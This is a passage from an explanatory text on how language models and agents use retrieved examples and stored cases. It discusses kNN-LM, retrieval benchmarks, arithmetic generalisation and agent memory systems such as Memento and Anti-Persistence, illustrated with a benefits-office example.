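2. To predict a new word, the program computes an embedding of the current text and finds the stored embeddings closest to it. Khandelwal and colleagues used the closest 1,024.
3. Each of these neighbours gets a weight of e^(−distance). The probability of a word is the total weight of the neighbours that have it as their next word, divided by the total weight of all the neighbours.
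4. The program mixes this probability with the model's own:

p(word) = λ × p(word, from the neighbours) + (1 − λ) × p(word, from the model)

Here λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight given to the store. The third step is an exemplar model in which the categories are words.

Suppose a file describes application N and ends with "Decision:". The model alone gives "granted" a probability of 0.40 and "refused" 0.60. The three nearest entries come from the files on cases 1, 3 and 4, at distances of 0.7, 1.1 and 1.3. Their weights are 0.50, 0.33 and 0.27, so the neighbours give "granted" a probability of (0.50 + 0.33)/1.10 = 0.75.

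| Next word | Model alone | Neighbours | Mixed, λ = 0.25 | Mixed, λ = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| granted | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| refused | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.37 |

Khandelwal and colleagues found that a λ of 0.25 worked best on the kind of text the model had trained on, and 0.65 on an unfamiliar kind. The more likely word changes from "refused" to "granted" only with the higher value.

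As in other exemplar models, how well the old decisions turned out has no effect on these numbers.

### Retrieving facts and retrieving cases

An entry in this kind of store is too small to be a case, because it contains only one word and an embedding of the text before it. Retrieval-augmented generation instead places whole passages in the model's input. Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced the name in 2020. According to Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, they showed that adding retrieved Wikipedia articles to the input could substantially improve a model's answers. Their method also combines the answers that different passages lead to:

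p(answer) = sum over passages of p(passage, given the question) × p(answer, given the question and the passage)

A passage that seems more relevant therefore counts for more. Many later systems just put several passages into one input.

A developer can also retrieve solved problems similar to the new one and place them in the input as worked examples. These are cases, but they usually lack a result because whoever collected them kept only correct solutions. In this respect they are more like Kuhn's textbook problems than the benefits office's files.

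The same program can retrieve facts or cases, depending on what is in its store, but the two need different checks when they are used for judgement. If the model retrieves the new statute on illness, someone can check that the text is genuine and in force, and the statute then replaces the old files. If the model retrieves case 3, the file may be accurate and still be a bad guide to N. The model has to work out whether the similarity between the cases matters, because the file doesn't contain that information. But where the regulations say only "for good reason", no passage of law will settle whether a flood qualifies, and an old decision about a flood would be more useful.

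*Case-Based or Rule-Based* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) tested how GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, uses worked examples. The researchers asked it to add three-digit numbers in base 9, where the digits stop at 8 and 8 + 1 = 10. Without examples, it was right about 9% of the time. The researchers then gave it ten worked examples, five random and five that differed from the new problem in a single digit. They removed different combinations of examples to measure how much each one contributed. In all 14 test problems, the similar examples contributed more on average than the random ones.

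So the model seems to have relied more on nearby solutions than on a general method worked out from all ten. However, the researchers chose the 14 problems because the examples had greatly improved the answers. They also suggest that on a familiar task, even dissimilar examples can help by reminding the model what to do.

Language models can also pick up a relation from examples that look nothing like the new problem, at least when the relation is simple. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Meta's Llama 3 70B received two short sequences with the pattern ABA or ABB and had to complete a third. It was right 95% of the time, even though the sequences were made of arbitrary pieces of text and had none in common. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025) reports near-perfect scores on another pattern task with random text, even for fairly small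 models, but also reports that this ability depends on the task's structure and the pieces of text used. Recognising a pattern such as ABA is also much easier than recognising an analogy between a flood and an illness.

### A new store for a new domain

Khandelwal and colleagues also took a model trained on Wikipedia and tested it on books. They measured its perplexity, where lower is better. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words that would leave the model as uncertain as it is.

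| Model trained on | Store | Perplexity on books |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | none | 34.84 |
| Wikipedia | books | 20.47 |
| Books | none | 11.89 |

Adding the store of books closed a little over 60% of the gap between the two models without changing any weights. In another test, a model trained on 100 million words and word pieces from Wikipedia, with a store of 3 billion, outperformed a model trained on all 3 billion, with a perplexity of 13.73 compared with 15.17. In the examples the researchers inspected, most of the improvement came from rare patterns such as names, facts and near-duplicate sentences.

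These results show that a language model can use cases from a domain it has not trained on. The researchers filled the store with text from the new domain, so the results don't show that cases from an old domain help in a new one. A benefits office that took over housing applications could fill its store with another office's housing files, but only if some office had already decided such applications and would share the files.

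Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, measured the effect of a mismatch between the retrieval store and the text being predicted. They gave three models with 7 to 8 billion weights either a general store, mostly Wikipedia text, reviews and news, or a store of mathematics textbooks. For Llama 2, perplexity on Wikipedia text fell from 10.63 to 9.74 with the general store but rose to 11.33 with the mathematics store. On mathematics textbooks, it fell from 7.90 to 7.23 with the mathematics store but rose to 8.75 with the general store. In all three models, the matching store improved predictions and the mismatched store made them worse, which is negative transfer.

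### Recall, reasoning and wrong neighbours

Better prediction of the next word does not always lead to better answers. Geng and colleagues tested their models on 22 sets of problems. Adding a store usually helped slightly on tasks that mainly require matching a text to familiar patterns, such as deciding whether a review is positive. On tasks that require combining several pieces of information, it mostly didn't help or made results worse. For example, Llama 2's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 14.8% to 12.1% with the general store.

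Many of the losses were smaller than one percentage point, and a few reasoning scores rose. The evidence that these stores damage reasoning is therefore weaker than the evidence that they don't improve it.

Two of the errors show how a wrong neighbour can change an answer. The model alone correctly named Tesco as the largest supermarket chain in the UK. With the store it answered Asda, because one retrieved text had the word "Asda" after "supermarket giant". The model alone also correctly answered 11 when asked to count three violins, three trombones, a flute and four trumpets. With the store it answered 10, a number that had followed similar wording in texts about travel routes and passwords. The retrieved texts resembled the question in how they led up to the next word, but were irrelevant to the answer.

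Geng and colleagues then removed the retrieval problem by making sure the right answer was always among the neighbours. The table gives Llama 3 8B's scores. On the last two tests, the score measures how many words the model's answer shares with the right one.

| Test | No store | Right answer always among the neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 55.8 | 95.6 |
| Natural Questions (search queries) | 23.6 | 46.4 |
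| HotpotQA (combining two facts) | 25.1 | 49.9 |

Finding the right entry therefore matters a great deal but isn't enough, partly because of how the mixing formula works. It adds up votes for the next word, and it counts a wrong neighbour's vote even if that neighbour's text is obviously about something else. It also can't connect a fact in one text with a fact in another.

A model that has retrieved passages in its input can compare them with the question and with one another, so in principle it can ignore a bad one. Lampinen and colleagues mixed irrelevant records with relevant ones in most of their experiments, and the models still benefited. But those models had trained with such mixtures, and at least one relevant record was always present. A passage about the old law on illness is a harder test than an irrelevant one, because it is on the right subject and was once correct. If the passage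 has no date, a model can't tell from the passage alone that it is out of date.

### Finding text that doesn't look relevant

The retriever, the program that searches the store, often learns from examples of questions and relevant texts, so it too can face a distribution shift. *BEIR* (2021) tested ten retrieval systems on 18 datasets from varied fields without training them on those datasets. BM25, a much older method that ranks texts by the words they share with the query, was hard to beat, and retrievers that compare embeddings often did worse. The systems with the best average results were slower and compared the query with each text in more detail.

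Matching words and topics is often enough to find a relevant fact, but it works less well for finding a case that has a similar solution. *BRIGHT* (2024) introduced a test of this harder retrieval. *QReason* (2026) describes BRIGHT's 1,384 queries, which come from fields such as economics, psychology, mathematics and programming. For example, a retriever may have to connect a mathematical problem with a theorem that the problem doesn't name.

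Scores on the test range from 0 to 100, based on how many relevant texts appear in the first ten results and how high they rank. The best retriever scored 24.3 in 2024, and adding a language model's reasoning to the queries still left every score below 30. *BRIGHT* also reports that strong retrieval can significantly improve a model's answers to reasoning problems.

Embedding models have improved since 2021, but the difficulty remains. *Reasoning Quality Matters* (2026) reports that Qwen3-Embedding-4B averages 64.1 on ten ordinary retrieval datasets and 16.3 on BRIGHT. *Learning to Retrieve via Reinforcement Learning in Embedding Space* (2026) lists BRIGHT scores of 14.5 for BM25 and 24.4 to 28.9 for retrievers designed for reasoning. These figures are for the original queries, without help from a language model at search time. *SmallReason-ColBERT* (2026) notes that retrieval by similarity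 is also known to fail on queries about a writer's stance, intent or irony.

BRIGHT happens to include both facts and cases. As *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) explains, some parts of the test ask for web passages that support an answer, while others ask for solved problems that use a similar method or the same theorem. *GEM* (2026) gives scores for each part with and without reasoning from GPT-4, so the two kinds can be averaged separately. These are the averages for one embedding model:

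| What the retriever has to find | Original query | With GPT-4's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting web passages (seven parts) | 22.2 | 29.0 |
| Similar solved problems (three parts) | 26.7 | 26.6 |

The reasoning helped with facts but made no difference on average to finding cases, perhaps because reasoning about one problem adds details that a useful similar case doesn't share. However, that average covers only three parts, and their results differed. The score rose from 27.1 to 33.0 on one part and fell from 14.4 to 10.1 on another, which uses competition mathematics.

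People have much the same difficulty, as Gick and Holyoak found with the fortress story. At the benefits office, a search for files like F would easily find other late applications but might well miss an old decision about a road closure that kept somebody from the post office.

### Models that seem to remember cases

A language model without a store keeps no separate record of its training examples, but it may still behave as if it were answering from similar ones. Hu and colleagues call this case-based reasoning, without claiming that the model looks anything up. They reasoned that if similar examples are missing from its training, a model that has learned a rule should still answer correctly, whereas one that relies on those examples should fail.

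Researchers trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to add two numbers from 0 to 99, which gives 10,000 possible problems. When they chose the training problems at random, the model answered all the others correctly. They then removed the 441 problems in which both numbers were between 40 and 60, which form a square on a grid of all the problems, and trained the model on the remaining 95.6%. It answered correctly near the edges of the square but failed in the middle, a region the researchers call a hole. Holes also appeared when they moved the square and in four other mathematical tasks. There was no hole when the square had a side of 10, presumably because every missing problem still had close neighbours.

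Teaching the model to write out the addition digit by digit changed which problems it got wrong. It now solved 42 + 43 but not 47 + 48. The second problem requires adding 4 + 4 and a carried 1 in the tens column, and every problem with that step was in the square left out of training. The model could recombine steps it had seen, a modest kind of adaptation, but it couldn't produce one it hadn't seen.

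Larger models gave less clear results. Hu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, a pretrained model, on addition in base 9 and found no obvious hole in its accuracy. When they replaced the digits with letters, so that 1 + 8 = 10 became B + I = BA, a hole appeared. GPT-3.5 correctly answered 97.5% of the problems in a square left out of training that extended 150 numbers from its centre in each direction, compared with 99.98% when the training problems were chosen at random.

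The small gap for GPT-3.5, which Hu and colleagues treat as a sign of case-based reasoning, is at least as good a sign that the model had learned something close to a rule, since it answered nearly all the problems far from any training example. The researchers also say that where no hole appears, the model may depend on cases other than the nearest ones. That may be so, but it makes their hypothesis hard to refute, because they count a hole as evidence for it but don't count the absence of one as evidence against it. The results with letters are stronger evidence, because a model that had learned to work out rules from examples should do equally well with either set of symbols.

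Stating the rule helped with unfamiliar problems. Hu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a short program for addition and trained it to quote and carry out each line. After training on only 100 examples with numbers of up to five digits, it added twelve-digit numbers correctly more than 95% of the time. It did far worse when trained on worked steps without the rule. This supports the reply to Schön that examples and principles work better together, though people can write down a complete rule for addition but not for practical judgement.

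Later work has not settled the question. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) cites findings that models good at ordinary addition did poorly with unfamiliar symbols, which is consistent with the letter experiment. De Leeuw et al. (2025), in *Semantic Deception*, say that research on whether models memorise addition or generalise supports both possibilities. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) examined a model's internals and found that training improved how it represented numbers, for example by their last digit, but its accuracy still collapsed on numbers with more digits than those it had trained on. Stronger models have smaller holes in the tests by Hu and colleagues, but success within the training range is still weak evidence of a rule that works beyond it.

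A similar caution applies to tests of judgement. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) examines whether models agree with people about when someone has broken a rule, such as one banning dogs from a restaurant to prevent disturbance. To rule out memory of the exact text, the researchers used new stories that went online only after the models' training cut-off. This precaution is sensible, but a new story about a noisy pet can still have many near neighbours in the training text. Removing them all, as Hu and colleagues did for sums, would be much harder for stories.

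### What retrieval can add to training

Schön thought that a remembered example could later provide useful information that nobody had extracted from it at the time. Lampinen and colleagues tested a version of this idea by comparing models that had only trained on past records with models that could also retrieve them.

Lampinen and colleagues started from the "reversal curse". A model trained on "Plato taught Aristotle" can say whom Plato taught, but may fail when asked who taught Aristotle. The same model answers easily if the original sentence is in its input. They argue that training stores information in a form suited to the task at hand, whereas the full record can serve a different task later. They compare this with old experiments in which rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water in a maze, but went straight to the food or water once they needed it.

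In one experiment, small models were trained from scratch on 20,000 invented facts, such as "X contains Y", and on the reversed forms of all but 200, then tested on the missing 200. In another, the models learned 4,096 codes, each of which replaced 40 symbols with others. For some codes, certain symbols appeared in the definition but never in an encoded message. The models could recite these definitions and could use them when they were in the input, but almost never encoded the unused symbols correctly from memory.

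The models with retrieval did very well on both tests. Showing them irrelevant records didn't have the same effect, nor did training the ordinary models on more text. This is good evidence that models can use a retrieved record in ways they can't use one they have only trained on. A benefits office has a similar reason to keep applicants' letters as well as the table. An official could later search the letters for mentions of floods, even though nobody thought floods mattered when the office decided those applications.

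The benefit depended on several conditions:

- **The right record was always present.** Lampinen and colleagues supplied at least one relevant record themselves, much as Gick and Holyoak gave some participants a hint. The low scores on BRIGHT suggest that a real retriever would often miss it.
- **The models needed practice in using records.** Some training texts contained both a fact and its reversal. Without such texts, the models with retrieval scored only about 12% on the missing reversals. They scored about 6% on the unused symbols when the training texts for the codes lacked similar practice.
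- **Simple facts were easier than actions.** In simulated mazes, retrieval helped models find objects they had passed but never had to reach. They still did much worse than on objects they had practised reaching.

Models trained in the ordinary way can also generalise when the data contains other clues. If most birds in the data have wings, a model can predict that eagles do without having been trained on that fact. Lampinen and colleagues found that both kinds of model did fairly well on reversals when such clues were strong.

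Several papers from 2026 suggest that the reversal curse is less fixed than it first seemed. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains how models that learn to fill in missing words anywhere in a text, instead of always predicting the next one, can learn a statement in one direction and use it in the other. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that language models can recognise reversed answers they can't produce, so the information is in the weights but hard to recall. It also finds that letting a model write out some reasoning before it answers can reduce the problem.

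*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared two training methods that let a model use the words on both sides of a gap. Both helped models answer reversed questions, but only if the training explicitly required the model to predict the name that the reversed question would ask for. Internally, the models seemed to store the two directions more like separate entries than as a single fact usable both ways. Such training can therefore prepare a model for a reversed question that its developers expected, but the office's old letters could also help with questions that nobody had thought of when the office filed them.

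## Agents that store their own attempts

A language model's weights normally stay fixed after release, so the model doesn't learn from the tasks it performs. An agent that uses the model can still improve if a program saves a record of each attempt and later adds useful records to the model's input.

Unlike the worked examples that developers collect, these records include failures and usually show how each attempt turned out, which makes them full cases. But nobody has checked them in advance, so an agent may later treat its own mistakes as examples to follow.

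### How Memento works

*Memento* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that answers questions by searching the web and combining what it finds. The agent uses two language models: a planner that decides what to do, and an executor that does it with tools such as a search engine and a program for running code.

1. The program looks up past cases that may help with the new question and adds them to the planner's input.
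2. The planner breaks the question into smaller tasks.
3. The executor carries out each task and records the result.
4. The planner reads the results and either writes a new plan or gives an answer.
5. The program stores the attempt as a new case.

Each case has the form (s, a, r). The state s is the question plus what the agent has found out so far. The action a is the plan, and the reward r is 1 for success and 0 for failure. To keep the case base compact, the program stores only the last step of each attempt, so a plan the agent tried and abandoned is lost unless the last state still includes it.

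This is the four-step cycle of case-based reasoning, with a language model doing the adaptation. CHEF depended on knowledge that Hammond supplied, whereas Memento's planner relies on what its model learned in training. This saves people from writing adaptation rules for each kind of question, but it also leaves them with no written rules to inspect.

Zhou and colleagues describe the agent's behaviour as a sum over the stored cases:

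p(action) = sum over cases of p(retrieving the case, given the state) × p(action, given the state and the case)

Suppose such an agent had to decide application N, which an ill applicant submitted nine days late. It retrieves case 1 with probability 0.5, case 3 with probability 0.3 and case 4 with probability 0.2. If the model would grant N with probability 0.9 after reading case 1, 0.8 after case 3 and 0.6 after case 4, the overall probability of a grant is 0.45 + 0.24 + 0.12 = 0.81. Case 4 was a refusal that turned out badly, and reading that result may make the model more likely to grant N. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's basic theory, the same case would only count against refusing.

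The formula is for an agent that retrieves one case at a time. In practice, Memento puts several cases in the planner's input, which lets the planner compare a success with a failure.

### Similar cases and useful cases

Memento comes in two versions, which retrieve cases differently. One compares embeddings of the new question and the old ones and takes the closest. The other learns which cases help. In that version, a small neural network estimates Q(s, c), the probability that the agent will succeed in state s if it has case c to refer to. After each attempt, training adjusts the network to reduce

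loss = −r log Q − (1 − r) log(1 − Q)

If Q is 0.8, the loss is 0.22 after a success and 1.61 after a failure, so a confident but wrong estimate leads to a large correction. The program then retrieves the cases with the highest Q.

Application F was delayed by a flood. When the stored cases are ranked by their similarity to F, case 4, the refusal of a healthy applicant, comes first. But the network could learn to retrieve case 1 for F if the agent had done better on earlier applications about strikes and road closures when it had case 1 to refer to. The network could also learn to retrieve a failed case that helps the agent avoid the same failure.

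Success is only a rough measure of a case's usefulness, because the agent will answer an easy question correctly whichever case it has. Trying different cases on similar questions would help to separate the usefulness of the case from the easiness of the question. In the theory that Zhou and colleagues start from, the agent does this by choosing cases partly at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(Q/α), where a larger α makes the choice more random. Memento always takes the cases with the highest Q instead, so it may never again retrieve a useful case if the network's estimate of its Q is too low.

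### What the cases add

Zhou and colleagues tested Memento on 3,197 questions from seven public sets, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the planner and o4-mini as the executor. They varied how many cases the planner received. They scored answers by F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one, and by partial match, in which another language model judges whether the two agree in meaning.

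| Cases retrieved | Average F1 | Average partial match |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.9 | 72.2 |
| 1 | 63.6 | 77.9 |
| 2 | 63.7 | 78.1 |
| 4 | 64.5 | 78.5 |
| 8 | 64.1 | 78.2 |
| 16 | 63.9 | 78.1 |
| 32 | 63.9 | 78.1 |

Most of the gain comes from the first case, and using more than four brings no further gain. Zhou and colleagues varied how many cases the planner reads, not how many the program stores. They conclude that a small, carefully chosen memory works best, but a larger store may still make it easier to find one good case.

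A single case may help the planner so much because it provides a plan suited to the particular question, or just because it shows what a good plan and a short answer look like, which almost any successful case could do. Comparing retrieved cases with randomly chosen ones would help to distinguish these explanations, but Zhou and colleagues report no such comparison.

They also report a larger gain for the full system, from 59.9 to 66.6, but the scores for the individual sets show that these averages aren't comparable. The 59.9 weights each set by its number of questions, while the 66.6 is a simple average in which the smallest set, with 125 questions, counts as much as the sets with 512. Weighting both by the number of questions gives 59.9 and 64.2, a gain of 4.3 points instead of 6.7.

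Planning made a much bigger difference than cases. An executor with tools but no planner scored 30.8 on the same questions, about 29 points less than the system with a planner and no cases. But cases did help on other tests, raising F1 by 4.5 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, and by 3.7 points on SimpleQA, a set of short factual ones.

### How new the held-out questions were

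Zhou and colleagues tested whether cases help with unfamiliar questions by filling the case base from four of the seven sets (Natural Questions, TriviaQA, HotpotQA and 2Wiki) and running the agent on the other three (MusiQue, Bamboogle and PopQA). Giving the agent four cases to refer to raised its scores by 4.7 to 9.6 points.

This is good evidence that cases can help with questions from a source that contributed nothing to the store. Zhou and colleagues chose the three sets because their questions differ in style and in the information they ask for. But the questions in all seven sets are open-domain, meaning they are factual and can be on any subject, and they have short answers that an agent can look up. HotpotQA and 2Wiki require combining facts, as do MusiQue and Bamboogle. A plan such as "find the film's director, then find where the director was born" works equally well for a question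 from any of these sets.

This is at most a covariate shift, in which the mix of questions changes but a good way of handling any particular question stays the same. The test includes nothing like the benefits office's new statute or F's flood.

The models may also have seen some of the questions in training, which would make those questions a poor test of how the models handle new situations. Giving the executor live search without a planner lowered its F1 from 48.8 to 30.8, and Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that it had been answering from what it learned in training. The evidence is weaker than the F1 scores suggest. Partial match fell only from 62.8 to 60.7, so much of the drop in F1 may be due to longer or differently worded answers.

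### Five rounds of practice

If storing attempts lets an agent learn, its advantage over an agent without cases should grow as the store fills. Zhou and colleagues compared three versions over five rounds:

| Version | Round 1 | Round 5 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cases | 78.65 | 84.47 | 5.82 |
| Cases retrieved by similarity | 79.84 | 84.85 | 5.01 |
| Cases retrieved by learned usefulness | 80.46 | 85.44 | 4.98 |

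The version without cases improved the most and finished within a point of the best version. Zhou and colleagues say the curves flatten because there are only about 3,000 questions, so the case base soon contains most of what it can hold and each later round adds little new. But that doesn't explain why the version without cases improved at all.

Zhou and colleagues don't define the score in this comparison. It may count a question as solved once the agent has solved it in any round so far. Repeated tries would then raise all three versions' scores without any learning, and the scores would converge as only the hardest questions remained. They do count this way on GAIA, a test of long tasks with tools, where they report that Memento solved 87.88% of the public validation questions within three attempts. With the same two models, it solved 70.91% in a single attempt.

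If the score isn't cumulative, something other than stored cases must have improved the agent. Either way, the five rounds don't show that an agent keeps getting better by accumulating cases. The simpler comparison of answers with and without a case is better evidence for Memento.

### Agents that repeat their records

Memento labels each stored attempt as a success or a failure, so the planner can tell them apart. Many agents store their attempts without such a label. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied three such agents over long runs. EHRAgent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, AgentDriver plans a car's path for the next few seconds, and the third identifies attacks on networks of connected devices. Most experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, but AgentDriver showed similar patterns with the larger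 GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

The more a new task resembled the task in the retrieved record, the more the agent's output resembled the old output. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following. The correlation alone doesn't show that the agents were copying, because similar tasks often have similar right answers. For better evidence, Xiong and colleagues let AgentDriver retrieve the same records but replaced the stored paths with correct ones. Its performance improved immediately. When they instead added random errors to the starting records, performance dropped sharply within 500 tasks.

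An agent that follows its records can also repeat its mistakes. Suppose an agent at the benefits office wrongly refuses F because it resembles case 4, then stores the refusal. The next flood victim's application will resemble F even more closely, so the agent is likely to refuse that one too and store a second bad precedent. Xiong and colleagues call this error propagation. In AgentDriver, when the agent stored every attempt, the gap between the ordinary agent and the one with corrected records widened over time.

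The study compared four policies for adding records. A fixed store keeps only the records the agent started with. Of the other three policies, one stores every attempt, one stores only attempts that a language model approves, and one stores only attempts that match the known correct answer. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed successfully.

| What the agent stores | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | Network agent |
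|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.89 | 40.53 | 60.25 |
| Every attempt | 13.04 | 32.48 | 60.00 |
| Attempts a model approves | 31.35 | 37.03 | 60.67 |
| Attempts that match the correct answer | 38.86 | 50.94 | 63.33 |

Storing every attempt was worse than storing none for all three agents, although the difference was negligible for the network agent. Storing only correct attempts was best for all three, but this policy relies on answers that an agent in real use wouldn't have. Xiong and colleagues use it to represent a human checking each attempt, which may be practical for a clinician's query but hardly for every few seconds of driving. Having a model approve attempts is easier, and it nearly doubled EHRAgent's score but left AgentDriver performing worse than with a fixed store.

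### Deleting records

Xiong and colleagues also tested two rules for deleting records. The first applies to records the agent has rarely or never retrieved over the last few hundred tasks. The second applies to records the agent has retrieved at least five times, with poor results on average.

Deleting rarely used records made the stores much smaller and changed performance by less than two percentage points. EHRAgent's store of correct attempts shrank from 1,012 records to 302. But average performance could stay about the same even after the loss of a pivotal case, Smyth and Keane's term for a case that no other record can replace.

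When Xiong and colleagues judged results against the correct answers, deleting records that led to poor results raised the network agent's accuracy from 63.33% to 67.67% and EHRAgent's from 38.89% to 42.65%. But when a language model judged the results, the network agent's accuracy fell from 60.67% to 53.08%, probably because the model sometimes judged good records to be bad.

Some of the deleted records were correct. Some had tasks that looked much like the new ones, but the agent's outputs still differed from the stored outputs. Xiong and colleagues call this misaligned experience replay. Such a record has surface similarity to the new task but lacks the structural similarity that would make its solution useful. The program can detect this by tracking what happens after each retrieval, but it needs several failures and a reliable judge.

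### Storing lessons instead of attempts

A trajectory is the full record of an agent's actions and observations on one task. It can run to dozens of commands and replies, most of which matter only to that task. Developers have therefore tried to store something shorter, such as an insight, which is a general lesson in words that a language model extracts from one or more trajectories.

Reflexion (2023) keeps an agent's written reflections on its attempts, and ExpeL turns trajectories into general rules. Agent Workflow Memory extracts sequences of steps that an agent uses often. ReasoningBank (Ouyang et al., 2025) stores insights from successes and failures. Each insight has a title, a short description and a paragraph of content.

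ReasoningBank and most similar systems use memories from the same kind of task. In *Memory Transfer Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether memories also help with other kinds of task. They used six sets of programming tasks, ranging from short competition problems to repairing real software and replicating astrophysics papers. For each set, the agent could retrieve three memories, all from the other five sets.

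They compared four forms of memory. A trajectory contained the agent's commands and their results, while a workflow contained only the commands that seemed reusable. A summary described the attempt and why it had succeeded or failed. Insights followed ReasoningBank's format, and the instructions for writing them prohibited mentioning specific files. The agent used GPT-5-mini and had three attempts at each task.

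Kim and colleagues used at most 100 tasks from each set. Their scores fit a total of 491 tasks, which makes it possible to convert the averages into numbers of tasks solved:

| Memory | Solved within three attempts | Number of tasks | Average for a single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.523 | 257 | 0.435 |
| Trajectories | 0.534 | 262 | 0.438 |
| Workflows | 0.538 | 264 | 0.449 |
| Summaries | 0.546 | 268 | 0.451 |
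| Insights | 0.560 | 275 | 0.454 |

The order is consistent with general memories carrying over better than detailed ones, but the differences are small. Agents solved five more tasks with trajectories than with no memory, and 13 more with insights than with trajectories. The lead of insights over trajectories comes from three of the six sets. On the other three, which contain 300 of the 491 tasks, agents solved 220 with trajectories and 217 with insights. One set has only 12 tasks, so its gain of 8.3 percentage points with insights is one extra task.

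Kim and colleagues don't report how many tasks the agent solved with one form of memory but not the other. If there were 60 such tasks, and chance alone decided which form worked, the totals would typically differ by about √60, or 8 tasks. A difference of 13 would then be some evidence of a real difference between the two forms, and a difference of 5 would be very little.

Insights also helped two other models. DeepSeek V3.2 solved 13 more tasks with them than without memory, and Qwen3-Coder solved 9 more, but Kim and colleagues report no trajectory results for these models. They compared insights that revealed a lot about their original task with more general ones that revealed little. The general ones did better by 1.1 percentage points on three of the sets, or about three tasks per run. Kim and colleagues also give a formal argument that more general insights work better, but it assumes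 that details from another field act as noise, which is most of what it is meant to prove.

Kim and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify how insights helped in cases where an agent succeeded with them and failed without them. Most of the benefit came from ways of working, such as inspecting files before editing them and testing each small change, and only 5.5% came from algorithms or other solution methods. In one example, advice to write a quick, self-contained test, drawn from a competition problem, helped the agent fix a bug in Django, a large web framework.

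### Lessons that reproduce mistakes

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, argue against storing such lessons. They describe a loop they call error reproduction. Suppose an agent at the benefits office infers the rule "refuse anyone more than a week late unless they were ill" and refuses F because of it. The office notices the rule is bad and deletes it, but the refusal stays on file. When the agent next looks for lessons in its past attempts, it may infer the same rule again.

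Their design, Anti-Persistence, stores trajectories and results but no lessons. For each new task, it does the following:

1. It finds up to ten similar past tasks and compares how well different ways of using memory worked on them.
2. It chooses one way. It can show the agent old trajectories unchanged, extract actions to imitate, write a general strategy, or list mistakes to avoid.
3. It retrieves suitable trajectories, usually up to five, and writes any guidance that the chosen method requires.
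4. The agent performs the task with this help.
5. The program stores the new trajectory and its result, and discards the guidance.

To make the choice, the program normally gives each method a score:

score = average reward + 0.5 × √(log N / n)

Here N is the number of similar tasks found, and n is the number of those on which the agent used the method. The average gives more weight to closer and more recent tasks, and the reward includes a small penalty for the extra work of writing guidance. In an invented example, an agent has to heat an egg and put it on a table. Of ten similar tasks, it had listed mistakes on two, with an average reward of 0.65, and extracted actions to imitate on four, with an average of 0.10. Listing mistakes scores 0.65 + 0.54 = 1.19, and extracting actions scores 0.10 + 0.38 = 0.48. The program therefore lists mistakes from earlier failures, including an attempt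 to heat a tomato the agent wasn't holding, and advises the agent to pick up the egg first.

The calculation is much like the averaged form of Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, applied to ways of using cases instead of to decisions. The square root raises the score of methods the agent has rarely tried, so the program is less likely to settle permanently on one that is merely good enough.

Wang and colleagues tested the design with three language models on three sets of tasks: household chores in a text-based world, online shopping, and simple science experiments. Each agent went through ten rounds of practice and then attempted separate tasks from the same set. These are the average success rates over the nine combinations:

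| What the agent keeps | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% |
| Lessons | 49.0% |
| Lessons and trajectories | 49.3% |
| Trajectories | 53.5% |
| Trajectories, with temporary guidance | 59.9% |

Agents with stored lessons did better than agents with no memory in all nine combinations, despite what the paper's title suggests. They did worse than agents with trajectories in seven. Adding lessons to trajectories also lowered the average, although this mixture was the best option for one model on the science tasks.

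A more direct test used the same guidance but either stored it for later tasks or discarded it. Discarding it was better in all four comparisons. Llama-4-Scout succeeded on 54.7% of household tasks when the program discarded the guidance and on 26.7% when the program stored it, slightly below the 29.3% it achieved with no memory. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, a stronger model on these tasks, the figures were 96.0% and 92.7%. Storing guidance may therefore do the most harm to models that write poor guidance or can't tell when it doesn't apply.

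These results show that stored guidance did harm, but they don't show that error reproduction was the reason. To look for the loop, Wang and colleagues flagged a lesson as bad if agents that retrieved it succeeded less often, by at least five percentage points, than agents that didn't. In most of the six combinations they examined, lessons were more likely to be bad if they came from attempts made under an earlier bad lesson. But earlier and later lessons about the same difficult kind of task will both look bad because the task is difficult. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the association doesn't establish a cause.

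Discarding lessons doesn't break the loop completely either, because temporary guidance still affects what the agent does, and the resulting trajectory goes into the store. Xiong and colleagues' agents stored no lessons, but their errors still spread from one record to the next.

### Whether the two findings conflict

Kim and colleagues found that insights did better than trajectories, but Wang and colleagues found that stored lessons did worse than trajectories. Two differences between the tests could explain the conflicting results.

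Kim and colleagues' memories came from other kinds of task. An exact command is useful if the next task has the same files and tools, but can be an obstacle if it doesn't. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the new tasks came from the same sets as the stored ones, and the science tasks included all 30 types that the agents had practised. An old trajectory for heating a tomato contains almost every step needed to heat an egg, while a general lesson may leave out a step. So trajectories may be better for close tasks and insights for distant ones.

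The other difference is feedback. Kim and colleagues created their insights once, before the test, and the agents never wrote new insights from attempts that the earlier ones had influenced. Errors therefore could not propagate over several rounds, so the experiment neither supports nor refutes Wang and colleagues' explanation.

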